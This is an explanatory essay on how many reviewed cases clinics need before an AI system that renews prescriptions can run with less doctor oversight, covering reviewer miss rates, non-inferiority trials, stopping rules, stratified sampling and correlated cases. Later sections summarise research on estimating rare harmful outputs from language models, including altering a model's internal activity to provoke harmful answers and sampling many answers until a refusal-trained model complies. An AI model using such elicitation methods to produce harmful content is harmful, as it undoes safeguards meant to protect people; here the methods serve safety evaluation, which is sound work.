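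A doctor who checks a renewal for blood-pressure tablets has an easier task than one who diagnoses a stranger or rates a mammogram, and may well miss fewer errors. But a renewal system might be wrong only once in 100 cases, which makes it harder to stay alert than in the two experiments, where the researchers made bad advice common. In the first worked example, reviewers miss 90% of failures. Neither experiment supports a share that high, but 50% seems quite possible.

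Reviewers' labels can become less reliable as the volume of decisions grows. *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, an opinion article in Insurance Thought Leadership, describes an insurer whose output rises from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000 after it adopts AI, while its review team stays the same size. If the team still had to read everything, it would have a fifth of the time for each decision. The article recommends recording how often people override the AI and what information they had. A falling override rate could mean that the AI has improved or that reviewers have stopped checking, and the clinics need another measurement to tell which.

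### Better labels and what they cost

In a blind review, the doctor decides before she sees the AI's answer, so it can't sway her, but she has to do the whole job herself. If checking a finished recommendation takes two minutes and deciding from the record takes six, she labels a third as many cases in the same time. Blind review may also lead to more wrong objections, because a doctor who would have accepted a sixty-day renewal as reasonable might have chosen ninety days on her own.

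The clinics could hide the AI's answer on only a random half of requests for a few weeks. Suppose that when the AI recommends renewal, doctors renew 95% of the time if they can see the recommendation and 85% if they can't. The ten-point gap shows how much the recommendation influences them. With about 140 of these requests in each half, the clinics would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large. They would still have to investigate some of the disagreements between doctors and the AI to learn whether the AI was causing mistakes or only changing decisions where either choice was reasonable.

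The effect of using several reviewers per case depends on how the clinics combine their verdicts. The next table assumes that each doctor misses half of the failures and rejects 2% of the sound decisions, that doctors' mistakes are independent, and that the AI fails 1% of the time.

| How the clinics label a case as a failure | Failures missed | Sound decisions rejected | Readings for 300 cases |
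|---|---|---|---|
| One doctor objects | 50% | 2% | 300 |
| One doctor objects and a second agrees with the objection | 75% | 0.04% | about 307 |
| At least two of three doctors object | 50% | 0.1% | 900 |
| Any of three doctors objects | 12.5% | 5.9% | 900 |

Majority voting nearly eliminates wrong objections, but it doesn't reduce missed failures if each doctor misses half of them. If each missed 60%, the majority would miss about 65%. To catch more failures, the clinics have to investigate whenever even one doctor objects, and many of those objections will turn out to be groundless.

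Doctronic's procedure resembles the second row. A second doctor reads only the disputed cases, so the agreement rate can rise but never fall. This second review, which raised the rate from 91% to 97%, probably removed some objections that were matters of taste. It may also have removed some that were right, and it couldn't reveal anything the first doctor had missed. In practice the doctors' mistakes are also not independent, because both read the same incomplete record.

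Clinics that want to settle each case beyond doubt could need far more than three verdicts per case. Research on AI evaluation has found that even 5 to 10 responses per item, from each model and each team of human evaluators, are often too few for a reliable statistical test. Language models can also answer the same request differently on another run. Ten verdicts on each of 300 cases would mean 3,000 readings. But the clinics mainly need an average failure rate, and for a fixed number of readings, they usually learn more about that rate from new patients than from more opinions on the same ones. Repeated readings of a small subset can then show how much the doctors' verdicts vary.

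Adjudication means having someone with more time or expertise, and ideally the patient's full record, decide which verdict on a case is right. To find missed failures, the adjudicators have to reread the disputes and a random sample of the agreements. Suppose doctors objected to 25 renewals out of 1,000. A panel could reread those 25 and 300 of the 975 that the doctors approved. If it found three failures among the 300, the best estimate would be about ten missed failures among the 975, but there could be as many as 25. This takes 325 careful readings on top of the original 1,000.

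The clinics can also measure m directly by putting renewals they know to be wrong into the doctors' queue and counting how many the doctors catch. Airport security services similarly add images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags. If the clinics planted 50 errors and the doctors missed 20, the estimate of m would be 40%, with an upper bound of about 53%. A clinic that used the upper bound would need 636 cases without an objection, instead of 299, to show a failure rate below 1%. The bounds on m and on the failure rate each have a 5% risk of being wrong, so the risk that at least one is wrong could be as high as 10%.

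Reviewers have to read the 50 planted cases on top of the 636, and staff have to make sure that none reaches a pharmacy. Planting cases also tests reviewers only on the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. Reviewers will look better than they are if the error is an obvious double dose, and worse if it is an interaction that few specialists would notice. Still, of these methods, this one takes the least work to find out whether reviewers are paying attention, and they may read more carefully if they know that some cases are planted.

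Later outcomes, such as a bleed after the AI renewed a blood thinner, depend less on doctors' opinions than labels do. But they take months to appear, and most wrong renewals do no visible harm. If one wrong renewal in 50 led to a hospital visit, counting only hospital visits would miss 98% of failures. The clinics would then need about 15,000 cases without such a visit to show a failure rate below 1%, and some patients go to hospital even when their prescriptions are right. Outcomes are more useful for checking the doctors' labels, and they remain available after release, when few decisions are labelled.

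### No worse than a doctor

Since doctors make mistakes and disagree with each other, some people would drop the fixed limit on failures and ask only that the AI be no worse than a doctor. Utah's remark that clinicians agree with the AI as often as with each other is an informal version of this standard. The standard is easier to defend to the public than an arbitrary failure rate, but it takes a lot of work to test.

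The clinics would assign requests at random to the AI or to a doctor, and an expert would judge every decision. No finite test can show that the AI is exactly as good, so they must choose a margin, such as one percentage point. If doctors fail 5% of the time, the AI has to show that its rate is below 6%. Suppose the AI really does fail 5% of the time, and the clinics want 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success. The number of requests needed in each group is

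(1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² ≈ 5,900.

The 1.645 comes from the confidence level and the 0.842 from the chance of success. The last factor in the numerator accounts for the fact that a failure rate near 50% varies more from sample to sample than one near zero. Counting both groups, the clinics need about 11,800 requests, or about a year's work at 1,000 a month. The test against a fixed limit of 1% needed only 299 cases, but it suited a system that hardly ever fails, whereas this test has to distinguish a failure rate of 5% from one of 6%.

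The trial can be smaller if the AI fails less often. If it fails only 4% of the time, about 1,330 requests in each group would be enough for the same margin. Where doctors already fail only 1% of the time, a one-point margin would let the AI fail twice as often as they do, so officials would want a narrower one. A margin of 0.2 points would require about 30,600 requests in each group.

A paired comparison can reduce the work. The AI and a doctor decide the same requests without seeing each other's answers. Requests that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference between their failure rates, so the required number depends only on how often exactly one of them fails. If that share is s, the formula becomes

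(1.645 + 0.842)² × s / 0.01².

Suppose the AI and the doctors both fail on the same 3% of requests, perhaps because those records are confusing, and each also fails alone on another 2%. Then s is 4% and the clinics need about 2,500 requests, less than a quarter of the 11,800. If their failures are independent, s is 9.5% and the clinics need about 5,900 requests. That halves the number of patients, but the AI and the doctors still make about 11,800 decisions in total.

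The paired method also leaves the expert less to judge if each decision is simply to renew or not. When the AI and the doctor give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the expert has to judge only the requests on which they differ, about 100 of the 2,500 in the example. The clinics' doctors already read every request under mandatory review, so the main extra burden is that they must decide without seeing the AI's answer.

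Careless experts make this test easier to pass. Suppose the AI fails 8% of the time and doctors fail 5%, a difference of three points. If the experts who judge both sets of decisions miss 80% of failures, they will record rates of 1.6% and 1%. The difference shrinks to 0.6 points, so the AI appears to be within the one-point margin. The clinics can guard against this by planting errors among the decisions the experts judge and using the share they miss to correct the difference.

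Officials also have to decide which doctors to compare the AI with. A covering doctor rushing through a queue will probably make more mistakes than one who has the full record and ten minutes for each patient, so a company would prefer a comparison with the rushed doctor, while the licensing board would prefer the other. Neither comparison quite fits patients who would otherwise have no doctor at all, though both set a higher standard than comparing the AI with going without the drug.

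## How rare failures distort the count

Even if doctors label every case correctly, a few hundred cases are weak evidence about rare failures. Suppose the clinics' AI gets one renewal in 1,000 wrong because it confuses two drugs with similar names. The chance that doctors see no such failure in n cases is 0.999ⁿ, which is 78% for 250 cases and 29% for 1,250. Those are the totals in Doctronic's contract if each patient makes one request. After release, at 1,000 renewals a month, about one patient a month would get the wrong drug.

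A clean record also does little to separate good systems from excellent ones. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, warn that near-perfect benchmark scores can hide the difference between a model that is right 99.9% of the time and one that is right 99.999% of the time. The better model would get through 250 cases without a failure almost every time, and the worse one would do so 78% of the time. If officials initially thought a system equally likely to be either model, they should still give a 44% chance that it is the worse one after 250 clean cases.

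AI developers face the same difficulty when they report that a model never misbehaved in testing. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study that found no misgrading by one model in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the model could still misgrade as often as about once in 930 runs.

Language models can also answer the same request differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer to each request, always choosing the most likely next word, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. When the researchers let the word choice vary and collected 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. A doctor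 who approves the AI's answer to a renewal request has checked only one of the answers it might have given.

### One failure in 250

A single failure can change whether doctors may stop reviewing. With no failures in 250 cases, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.2%, and with one failure it is about 1.9%. Clinics with a tolerable rate of 1.5% could therefore end review if they found no failures, but would have to continue if they found one. A system with a true failure rate of 0.2%, well below the tolerable rate, has a 61% chance of getting through 250 cases without a failure, so two clinics with identical systems could easily reach opposite decisions.

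The first failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate by about 58%, whether doctors check 250 cases or 1,250. The second raises it by another third, and each later failure raises it by a smaller percentage. A rule that allows a few failures in a larger sample is therefore less sensitive to a single failure than a rule that allows none.

If months of reviewing depend on one case, the company will look hard for a reason not to count it. It might argue that the patient misled the AI by typing the wrong dose, but patients will also type wrong doses after release. If the clinics require 299 cases without a failure but always find a reason to drop a single failure, they are in effect allowing one. A system that fails 1% of the time then has a 20% chance of release instead of 5%.

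Some cases don't belong in the count, such as a test request from a member of staff. The clinics can write down such exclusions before the trial and have someone who doesn't know whether the AI was right apply them. They must drop correct decisions on the same grounds as wrong ones. If they exclude requests in which the patient typed the dose, people should keep reviewing those requests after release.

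A proposal to narrow the category is harder to judge. If the AI fails on a patient with kidney disease, the clinics might sensibly keep all such patients under review. But nearly every failure has some feature the clinics could use to exclude it from the category, and the remaining cases will then show no failures, whatever the true failure rate. The clinics therefore need fresh cases to test the narrower category.

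Engineers may instead fix the cause of the failure and ask to keep the count. How much the fix helps depends on how many other causes remain, which engineers can't tell from one failure. If a single fault caused the whole 1% failure rate, the system is now sound. If 20 equally common faults caused it, fixing one lowers the rate only to 0.95%. In that case, a system would have about a 21% chance of release if the clinics allowed one repair without restarting the count. If they restarted it, the repaired system would have about a 6% chance of getting through the next 299 cases without a failure. Clinics that repaired every failure and never restarted the count would end review after 299 cases no matter what the doctors found.

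### Fatal errors and trivial ones

A failure rate counts a fatal error as one error, the same as any other. Suppose one AI makes ten mistakes in 1,000 prescription renewals, all of them in the number of tablets, and another makes five, one of which kills a patient. The second AI has half the failure rate. But if the clinics treat a death as 100 times as bad as an ordinary mistake, the second AI has a harm score of 104, compared with 10 for the first.

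Weighting failures like this greatly increases the number of cases the clinics need. Conformal risk control allows for the worst possible loss in the next case, so at a 1% limit the minimum of 99 cases holds only if every failure counts as 1. If the worst failure counts as 100, the clinics need 9,999 cases, even if the AI has made no mistakes. One ordinary failure would add 100 cases, and one fatal failure would add 10,000.

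The clinics could instead set separate limits, such as 1% for all failures and 0.01% for fatal ones. To show with 95% confidence that the AI meets the stricter limit, they would need about 30,000 cases without a fatal failure. With either method, 250 cases are too few to show whether fatal failures are rare enough.

Somebody also has to choose the weight, and officials may find it no easier to justify than the tolerable failure rate. If a death counts as 1,000 ordinary mistakes instead of 100, conformal risk control requires 99,999 cases. Removing drugs that could kill is a more convincing way to reduce the requirement. If the worst remaining failure counts as 10 ordinary mistakes, the clinics need only 999 cases.

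A single pass mark, like Legion's limit on disagreement, doesn't reflect these differences. Four disagreements in 250 requests could mean that four patients received 90 tablets instead of 60, or that four received a dangerous combination of drugs. The clinics could record how serious each failure was before anyone calculates the total, so that a company can't downgrade the failures that would block the release.

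### When few patients are ill

An AI can have a very low failure rate without doing its most important job. Suppose one renewal request in 200 comes from a patient who should not have the drug. An AI that approved every request would be right 99.5% of the time. There is a 29% chance that 250 cases would include no such patient, in which case the AI would get through them without a failure. If doctors caught every mistake, the AI would also pass both of Legion's marks about 96% of the time.

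To detect such an AI, the clinics have to measure sensitivity, the share of dangerous requests that it stops. Only dangerous requests count towards this figure. The same applies to medical screening. To show with 95% confidence that a system misses no more than 5% of patients with a disease, researchers need 59 patients who have it and no misses. The rarer the disease, the more people they have to examine to find those 59:

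| Share of patients with the disease | Patients needed, on average, to find 59 cases |
|---|---|
| 20% | 295 |
| 5% | 1,180 |
| 1% | 5,900 |
| 0.5% | 11,800 |
| 0.1% | 59,000 |

Researchers can save work by recruiting patients who are more likely to be ill, as the IDx-DR team did when it sought out people with poorly controlled blood sugar. Sensitivity concerns only people who have the disease, so including a larger share of them in the sample doesn't distort it. The measured sensitivity can still be too high if the recruits have more advanced disease than most patients, because advanced disease is usually easier to detect.

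People also find rare problems harder to notice. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a field experiment, labellers missed significantly more of the positive cases when positives were less common, and so did the models that learned from their labels. A clinic that plants wrong renewals to measure how many its doctors miss may therefore underestimate the share they would normally miss. If one in ten renewals in the queue is a planted error, the doctors may be more alert than they would be if real errors came once in 1,000 cases.

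### When to stop reading documents

Lawyers face the same problem when they search a company's files for documents relevant to a lawsuit, and so do researchers who look for every published study on a medical question. In both fields, software ranks the documents by how relevant they seem, and people read from the top. They save work only if they stop before the end and leave the rest unread.

Shao's *Validation in Review 101*, an introduction from the legal-software company Relativity, explains two measures that are easy to confuse. Recall is the share of relevant documents that people have found, and elusion is the share of discarded documents that are relevant. Elusion can be close to zero even when recall is poor.

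Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 documents are relevant. Reviewers read 2,000 and find 500 of the relevant ones, so recall is 50%. The other 500 are among the 98,000 unread documents, an elusion rate of 0.5%. If the reviewers check a random 250 of the unread documents, there is a 28% chance that they find nothing relevant and conclude that they are done. Finding nothing in a sample of that size puts the upper bound on the elusion rate at 1.2%, which would allow almost 1,200 relevant documents to remain, and recall could be as low as 30%.

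The clinics could misjudge how well the AI catches dangerous requests if they checked only a sample of the renewals it had approved. Few of those would be dangerous even if the AI had approved half of all the dangerous requests.

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, devised a test that deals with recall directly. The reviewers choose a target, such as 95%, and work out how many relevant documents must remain if they have missed it. In the example above, they have found 500. With 26 left, recall would be just over 95%, and with 27 it would be just under. They then draw unread documents at random until the result would be unlikely if 27 or more remained. The chance that a sample of n documents contains none of the 27 is roughly

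(1 − n/98,000)²⁷.

This falls below 5% at about 10,300 documents. If the reviewers find relevant documents before then, they recalculate how many could remain and usually have to read more. Here they would probably find the first one within a few hundred documents, because 500 remain.

Proof requires the largest samples when relevant documents are rare. One of Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's test collections had only 47 relevant documents among 5,999. When reviewers using the software had found 45 of them, 5,029 documents were still unread, and the reviewers had to show that fewer than three of these were relevant. By the formula, that takes a sample of about 3,200 with no relevant documents in it. In another collection, they had to show that fewer than 13 of 3,369 unread documents were relevant, which takes such a sample of only about 700.

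Callaghan and Müller-Hansen simulated reviews of 21 collections, 100 times each, with a 95% recall target and 95% confidence. The test missed the target in 3.29% of runs and saved 15% of the reading on average. A variant that treats the documents people have already read in ranked order as a random sample missed it in 0.95% of runs and saved 17%. The common rule of thumb of stopping after 50 irrelevant documents in a row saved 41% but missed the target in 39% of runs. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* (Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues, 2024) reports that recall with this rule was as low as 53% at the 5th percentile of runs.

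The 2020 paper doesn't formally correct for repeating the test as reviewers read on, but a later comparison suggests the omission does little harm in practice. Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, tried 15 stopping methods on 81 collections. The table gives some of their results, all for a 95% target except the last row, which has no target.

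| Stopping rule | Runs that missed the target | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's test | 0% | 100% |
| Estimate from the software's scores, with a margin for error | 0% | 100% |
| Estimate from the software's scores, without a margin | 91% | 24% |
| Estimate from an initial random sample | 51% | 89% |
| A fixed number of irrelevant documents in a row | No target | 34% |

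When the researchers lowered the target to 80%, the scores with a margin failed in 3% of runs, while Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's test still never stopped too early. A test with 95% confidence may stop too early once in 20 runs, so a perfect record suggests it is too cautious. At the 95% target, people still had to read about a third of the remaining documents after reaching it. Müller-Hansen also co-wrote the comparison, as the paper discloses. The researchers excluded collections in which fewer than about 1% of documents were relevant, so the results don't cover the conditions most like a search for rare failures.

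Many stopping rules fail because the software finds relevant documents in clusters. Reviewers may read many irrelevant documents in a row before they reach another kind of relevant one that the software had ranked low. *When to stop reviewing* (Kempny, Annac and colleagues, 2026) describes a real review in which the reviewers stopped after 100 irrelevant papers in a row, with more than 32,000 unread, and later found relevant studies among the unread papers. In the paper's 35,000 simulations on five collections, estimating the total number of relevant documents from an initial sample worked reliably only 2% of the time. The study didn't test Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's method.

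*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies a statistical method that ecologists use to estimate how many animals or species they haven't seen. With a 95% target, its cautious version achieved an average recall of 95.92%. An average just above the target doesn't mean that most reviews reached it, and many perfect results can offset a few poor ones. With a 100% target, average recall was 98.02%.

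Some researchers doubt that recall is the right target, since a large study can settle a question that ten small ones would barely affect. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, let reviewers stop screening once they could tell whether a diagnostic test was good enough for a stated purpose. Their better method found only 31% to 42% of the relevant studies, depending on the question, but led to the same conclusion as the full evidence in 93% to 97% of cases. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) also bases stopping on the consequences of the decision that the evidence will inform.

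The clinics can use this idea when deciding on release, because that depends only on whether the failure rate is tolerable, but they can't apply it to individual patients. A missed study may not matter if the other studies support the same conclusion, but the AI's good decisions about other people don't help a patient who gets a dangerous drug.

Few published reviews let readers judge the risk. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 96 reviews that had excluded documents automatically, and 57 of them didn't state their stopping rule. The standard is often looser in legal work. Repke and colleagues note that lawyers seem to accept recall targets of 70% or lower.

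### Checking the risky cases first

Doctors can find failures much faster if they know where to look. Suppose the AI fails once in 1,000 renewals overall, and 90% of its failures occur among the 5% of patients with kidney disease or long lists of drugs. The failure rate in this risky group is

0.9 × 0.001 / 0.05 = 1.8%.

Doctors who check only this group will find the first failure after about 56 cases on average, compared with 1,000 if they choose cases at random.

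Checking more cases from the risky group is especially useful after release. At 1,000 renewals a month, a random monthly audit of 50 would find a failure about once every 20 months. If doctors took half of the 50 from the risky group, they would find one about every two months with the same amount of work. They would also learn sooner if a software change had made things worse for those patients.

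However, finding failures quickly doesn't show that they are rare. If doctors check 299 risky renewals and find no failure, they have good evidence about the risky 5% of patients and almost none about the other 95%. The clinics also have to choose the risky group before they know where the failures are. If they base it on past mistakes, they will look hardest for the kinds of failure they have already seen.

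To estimate the overall failure rate, the clinics can use stratified sampling. They take a random sample from each group and weight each group's failure rate by its share of all renewals:

overall rate = 0.05 × risky rate + 0.95 × other rate.

Suppose doctors check 500 renewals in each group and find nine failures in the risky group and none in the other. Without weights, the failure rate would appear to be nine in 1,000, or 0.9%. Because the risky group makes up only 5% of all renewals, the correct estimate is 0.05 × 1.8% = 0.09%, ten times lower. Clinics that forgot the weights might keep reviewing a sound system for years.

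The weights also make failures outside the risky group count for more. One failure among the other 500 renewals would add 0.95 × 0.2%, or 0.19 percentage points, and triple the estimate. Even with no failures among those 500, their upper bound is 0.6%. Adding the weighted bounds for the two groups gives about 0.7% overall, compared with 0.47% for a random sample of 1,000 renewals with one failure. In this example, checking the risky cases helps doctors find failures but makes it harder to prove that the overall rate is low, because they check fewer ordinary patients.

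### Making the AI fail more often

Some researchers use importance sampling, in which they alter a language model so that it fails more often, then calculate how often the original would have failed. Angell and colleagues changed a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely. They weighted each answer by the probability that the original model would have produced it, divided by the probability that the altered model would. The original model's estimated failure rate is the sum of the harmful answers' weights divided by the total number of answers.

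Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the altered model gives it once in ten. The altered model gives it 1,000 times as often, so each occurrence counts as 0.001 of a failure. In 500 answers from the altered model, the harmful one appears about 50 times, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues used this method to match estimates from direct sampling, with 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct sampling needed.

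The method can go badly wrong if the alteration misses one of the ways a model fails. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. Suppose the original model also gives a different harmful answer once in 10,000 times, but the altered model gives it only once in a million. A sample of 500 answers from the altered model has a 0.05% chance of including it. The estimate will probably leave it out and so miss half of the true failure rate. If the answer does appear once, its weight of 100 adds 20 percentage points to the estimate.

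Reichherzer and colleagues use a similar idea to estimate how much a round of safety training has reduced a fault. They measure how the training changed the probability of each next word, then shift the probabilities in the opposite direction. In the paper's main example, a model completes a line of code that compares two secret passwords. It fails if it writes a plain comparison, because the time this takes can leak information about the secret. The failure is so rare that 2,000 runs typically contain none. After the researchers shifted the probabilities back by 5.5 times the original change, 124 of 1,024 runs failed.

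The failure rate usually changes by a roughly constant factor with each step back towards the trained model, so the researchers can estimate that factor and extrapolate to the trained model's rate. If the factor is five, 5.5 steps reduce the rate from 12% to about 1.7 in 100,000. If it is six, they reduce it to 0.6 in 100,000, so a small error in the factor makes a large difference. Reichherzer and colleagues found a way to estimate the factor from a single batch of failures by calculating how a small further push would change the probability of each one.

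Across 41 tests, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. With up to about 1,000 labelled runs, plus some unlabelled ones, the method could estimate rates down to about one in 100,000. But this accuracy in tests does not provide a 95% upper bound on the rate, so if the clinics used such an estimate, they would want it to be well below the tolerable rate.

Extrapolation can also miss some forms of failure. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes mixing a model with a less safe version and measuring how often the mixture fails. A commenter imagined a model that sometimes insults people. If the mixture says "numbskull" more often than the original model but "buffoon" no more often, extrapolating from the mixture will count only the first insult. Reichherzer and colleagues found a similar problem with importance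 sampling, which sometimes missed the true failure rate by a large margin on longer pieces of code, which could fail in several ways. Extrapolation did better in those tests.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate how often rare failures occur without altering the model. They start many answers, keep checking which seem to be heading towards a failure, and use more computing power on those. Other researchers search for requests that trigger failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that these searches often find none for the rarest failures, so the estimate falls to zero.

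The clinics couldn't easily use these methods for renewals. The techniques that alter a model, and the one from Liu and colleagues, require access to the model's internal workings, which a company renting the model from another developer may not have. The studies also used software to decide whether an answer was a failure, whereas the clinics would need a doctor or a trusted substitute. Most of the methods estimate how often one particular request gets a bad answer. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording of a request could change this rate by several orders of magnitude, so the clinics would still need a representative sample of requests.

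### Forecasting the worst case

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict what will happen when a model handles far more requests than its developers tested. They estimated the probability that the model would misbehave on each test request. A request with a 0.1% chance of misbehaviour will probably get an acceptable answer in a test, but it is riskier than one with a 0.0001% chance. They used these differences to forecast how risky the riskiest request would be among a much larger number.

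They found that −ln p for the riskiest request often falls by a roughly constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. In this invented example, it falls by a quarter:

| Number of requests | −ln p for the riskiest | Chance that it gets a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 12 | 0.0006% |
| 1,000 (tested) | 9 | 0.012% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.75 | 0.12% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 5.06 | 0.63% |

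On a scale where this pattern is linear, Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten riskiest test requests and extend it.

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the probability for the riskiest request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponded to a factor of about 50, so some were very far off. With 900 requests used to forecast 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. Forecasts of how often requests would cross a set level of risk were more accurate, with a typical error of a factor of six or seven.

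A forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because it may persuade a company to release an unsafe system. Forecasts of the riskiest request were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on average requests. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* explains that the more complex method tends to overestimate risk in typical conditions, but may underestimate it when the test requests miss a rare group on which the model fails often. The clinics could easily have such a group. If one patient in 1,000 takes a drug that the AI always confuses with another, 250 test requests will probably include none of them, and extrapolating from the other results would not reveal the problem.

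*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) reports that developers can fine-tune a model to make these forecasts much more accurate, with little or no loss of safety or performance. It also warns that deliberately provoking many severe failures can be dangerous, even during testing. For an AI that only proposes renewals, the clinics could run such tests on old requests without sending anything to a pharmacy.

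Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a forecast based on ten requests is sensitive to chance. They checked the method only on sets of requests up to about 1,000 times the size of the test, and they drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source.

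## Whether past cases speak for later ones

Jones and colleagues could draw their test requests and their later ones from the same source, but the clinics can't, because their later requests will come from patients who haven't asked yet. Every count, whether Utah's 250 or the statistician's 299, depends on the labelled cases and the unread ones being exchangeable. This means their order carries no information, so if someone shuffled renewals from before and after release, nobody could tell which were which.

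### A bad group inside a good category

Suppose 2% of renewals are for patients with advanced kidney disease, and the clinics' AI gets 30% of those wrong but makes no mistakes on the rest. Its overall failure rate is 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.6%, which is within a limit of 1%. A sample of 300 cases would include about six of these patients and two failures, which doctors might attribute to chance. After release, at 1,000 renewals a month, about six kidney patients a month would get a wrong renewal.

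Labelling more cases doesn't help, because this system's overall failure rate is below 1%. It would have about a 70% chance of passing the test that checks about 2,550 renewals and allows 17 failures, and a higher chance of passing a longer test with the same 1% limit.

The clinics could instead make kidney patients a separate category. To show that the AI fails on fewer than 1% of them, doctors would need 299 cases with no failures. These patients send one request in 50, so that would take about 15,000 renewals, or 15 months. Doctors would need far fewer cases to find the fault, since reviewing ten of these patients' renewals would give them a 97% chance of seeing at least one failure. They could also keep reviewing this group indefinitely, since they would have to read only 20 renewals a month.

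However, someone has to think of kidney disease first. If the clinics divided renewals by nine classes of drug, three age bands, and good or poor kidney function, they would have 54 groups. They would need more than 16,000 labelled cases to clear every group, even if the requests were spread evenly across the groups.

Utah's medication groups may still be too broad. The largest of the nine drug classes in Doctronic's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy covers inflammation and pain, and its roughly 50 drugs include lidocaine patches, hay-fever tablets, asthma inhalers and prednisone. If the groups follow these classes, 250 prescriptions could be enough to clear the whole class, even if hardly any were for prednisone. Legion Health's category is narrower because, according to the office, its system can't renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines.

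For pilots that start new treatments, such as Nolla's, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires at least 95% agreement with doctors and no missed "hard stops" across hundreds of cases before a company can apply for lighter review. A hard stop is a rule that prevents the AI from treating someone, for example because she is pregnant. Counting missed hard stops separately is sensible, but few patients may trigger one. If six patients in 300 do and the AI catches all six, the upper bound on the share of hard stops it misses is still 39%.

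Statisticians have a compromise between one count for everything and a full count for every group. In partial pooling, they combine each group's own record with the overall failure rate:

(failures in the group + w × overall rate) / (cases in the group + w).

The weight w is the number of cases that the overall rate counts as. With an overall rate of 1% and a weight of 100, a group with no failures in 50 cases gets an estimate of 0.67% instead of an implausible zero. On the same assumptions, each group would need about 200 cases without a failure to show a rate below 1%, so nine groups would need 1,800 instead of 2,691.

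Pooling can also hide a fault. If doctors found three failures in a group's first ten cases, the formula would reduce the estimate from 30% to 3.6%. Statisticians usually choose w by measuring how much the groups differ. Nine groups with few failures provide too little evidence for that, so somebody has to judge how alike the groups are. Pooling makes sense for two blood-pressure tablets that doctors renew after the same checks, but it is harder to defend for a blood-pressure tablet and a blood thinner.

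### Twenty chances to pass by luck

Splitting a category gives the company more chances to pass a test by luck. If the clinics test 20 categories at 95% confidence, and the AI fails at exactly the tolerable rate in all of them, one category will pass on average, and the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Categories where the AI fails much more often than that rarely pass. If the AI failed 2% of the time in all 20, the chance that any of them passed the 299-case test would be about 5%.

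As with several cutoffs, the clinics can correct for this by dividing the 5% risk equally, which leaves 0.25% for each category. At a 1% limit, the number of clean cases needed in each category is

n ≥ ln(0.0025) / ln(0.99) ≈ 596.1,

or 597 instead of 299. For Doctronic's nine groups it would be 517. Testing 20 categories therefore only doubles the count for each one, but sound systems suffer too. One that fails once in 1,000 cases would pass in a given category 55% of the time, compared with 74% before the correction.

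Officials could settle for a weaker promise, that on average no more than 5% of the categories they release are unfit. Under the usual method, devised by Benjamini and Hochberg, the number of cases each category needs depends on how many categories have clean records. If all 20 do, 299 cases in each are enough. If only ten do, each of the ten needs 368. The weaker promise may suit a company that adds up its mistakes across all categories, but it doesn't protect patients in a category that shouldn't have been released.

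### When 250 renewals come from 50 patients

All these calculations also assume that one failure doesn't make another more likely. Several renewals for one patient break this assumption, because they all rely on the same medical record.

To see how much less such renewals are worth, count each wrong renewal as 1 and each right one as 0, and let σ² be the variance of a single renewal. For m independent renewals, the variance of the total is mσ². If any two renewals for the same patient have a correlation of ρ, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds ρσ², and the variance becomes

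mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is called the design effect. With 50 patients who renew five times each and a correlation of 0.5, it is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The 250 renewals give about as much information as 250/3, or 83, independent ones. If doctors find no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3.5% instead of the 1.2% for 250 independent renewals. To match 299 independent cases, the clinics would need 897 renewals from about 180 patients.

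The design effect measures how much an average varies, so it is only a rough guide to the value of a clean record. Under the beta-binomial model, a common way to describe repeated cases, 250 clean renewals would be worth about 114 independent ones. They can't be worth less than 50, one for each patient.

Utah's revised rule makes this problem more likely because it counts prescriptions, while the signed contract counts patients. Doctronic can renew a drug for 30 days at a time, so one patient could supply several of a group's 250 prescriptions. The contract limits how many refills a patient can have before seeing a clinician, which also limits how many prescriptions one patient can supply. The state could avoid the problem by counting only each patient's first renewal in a group.

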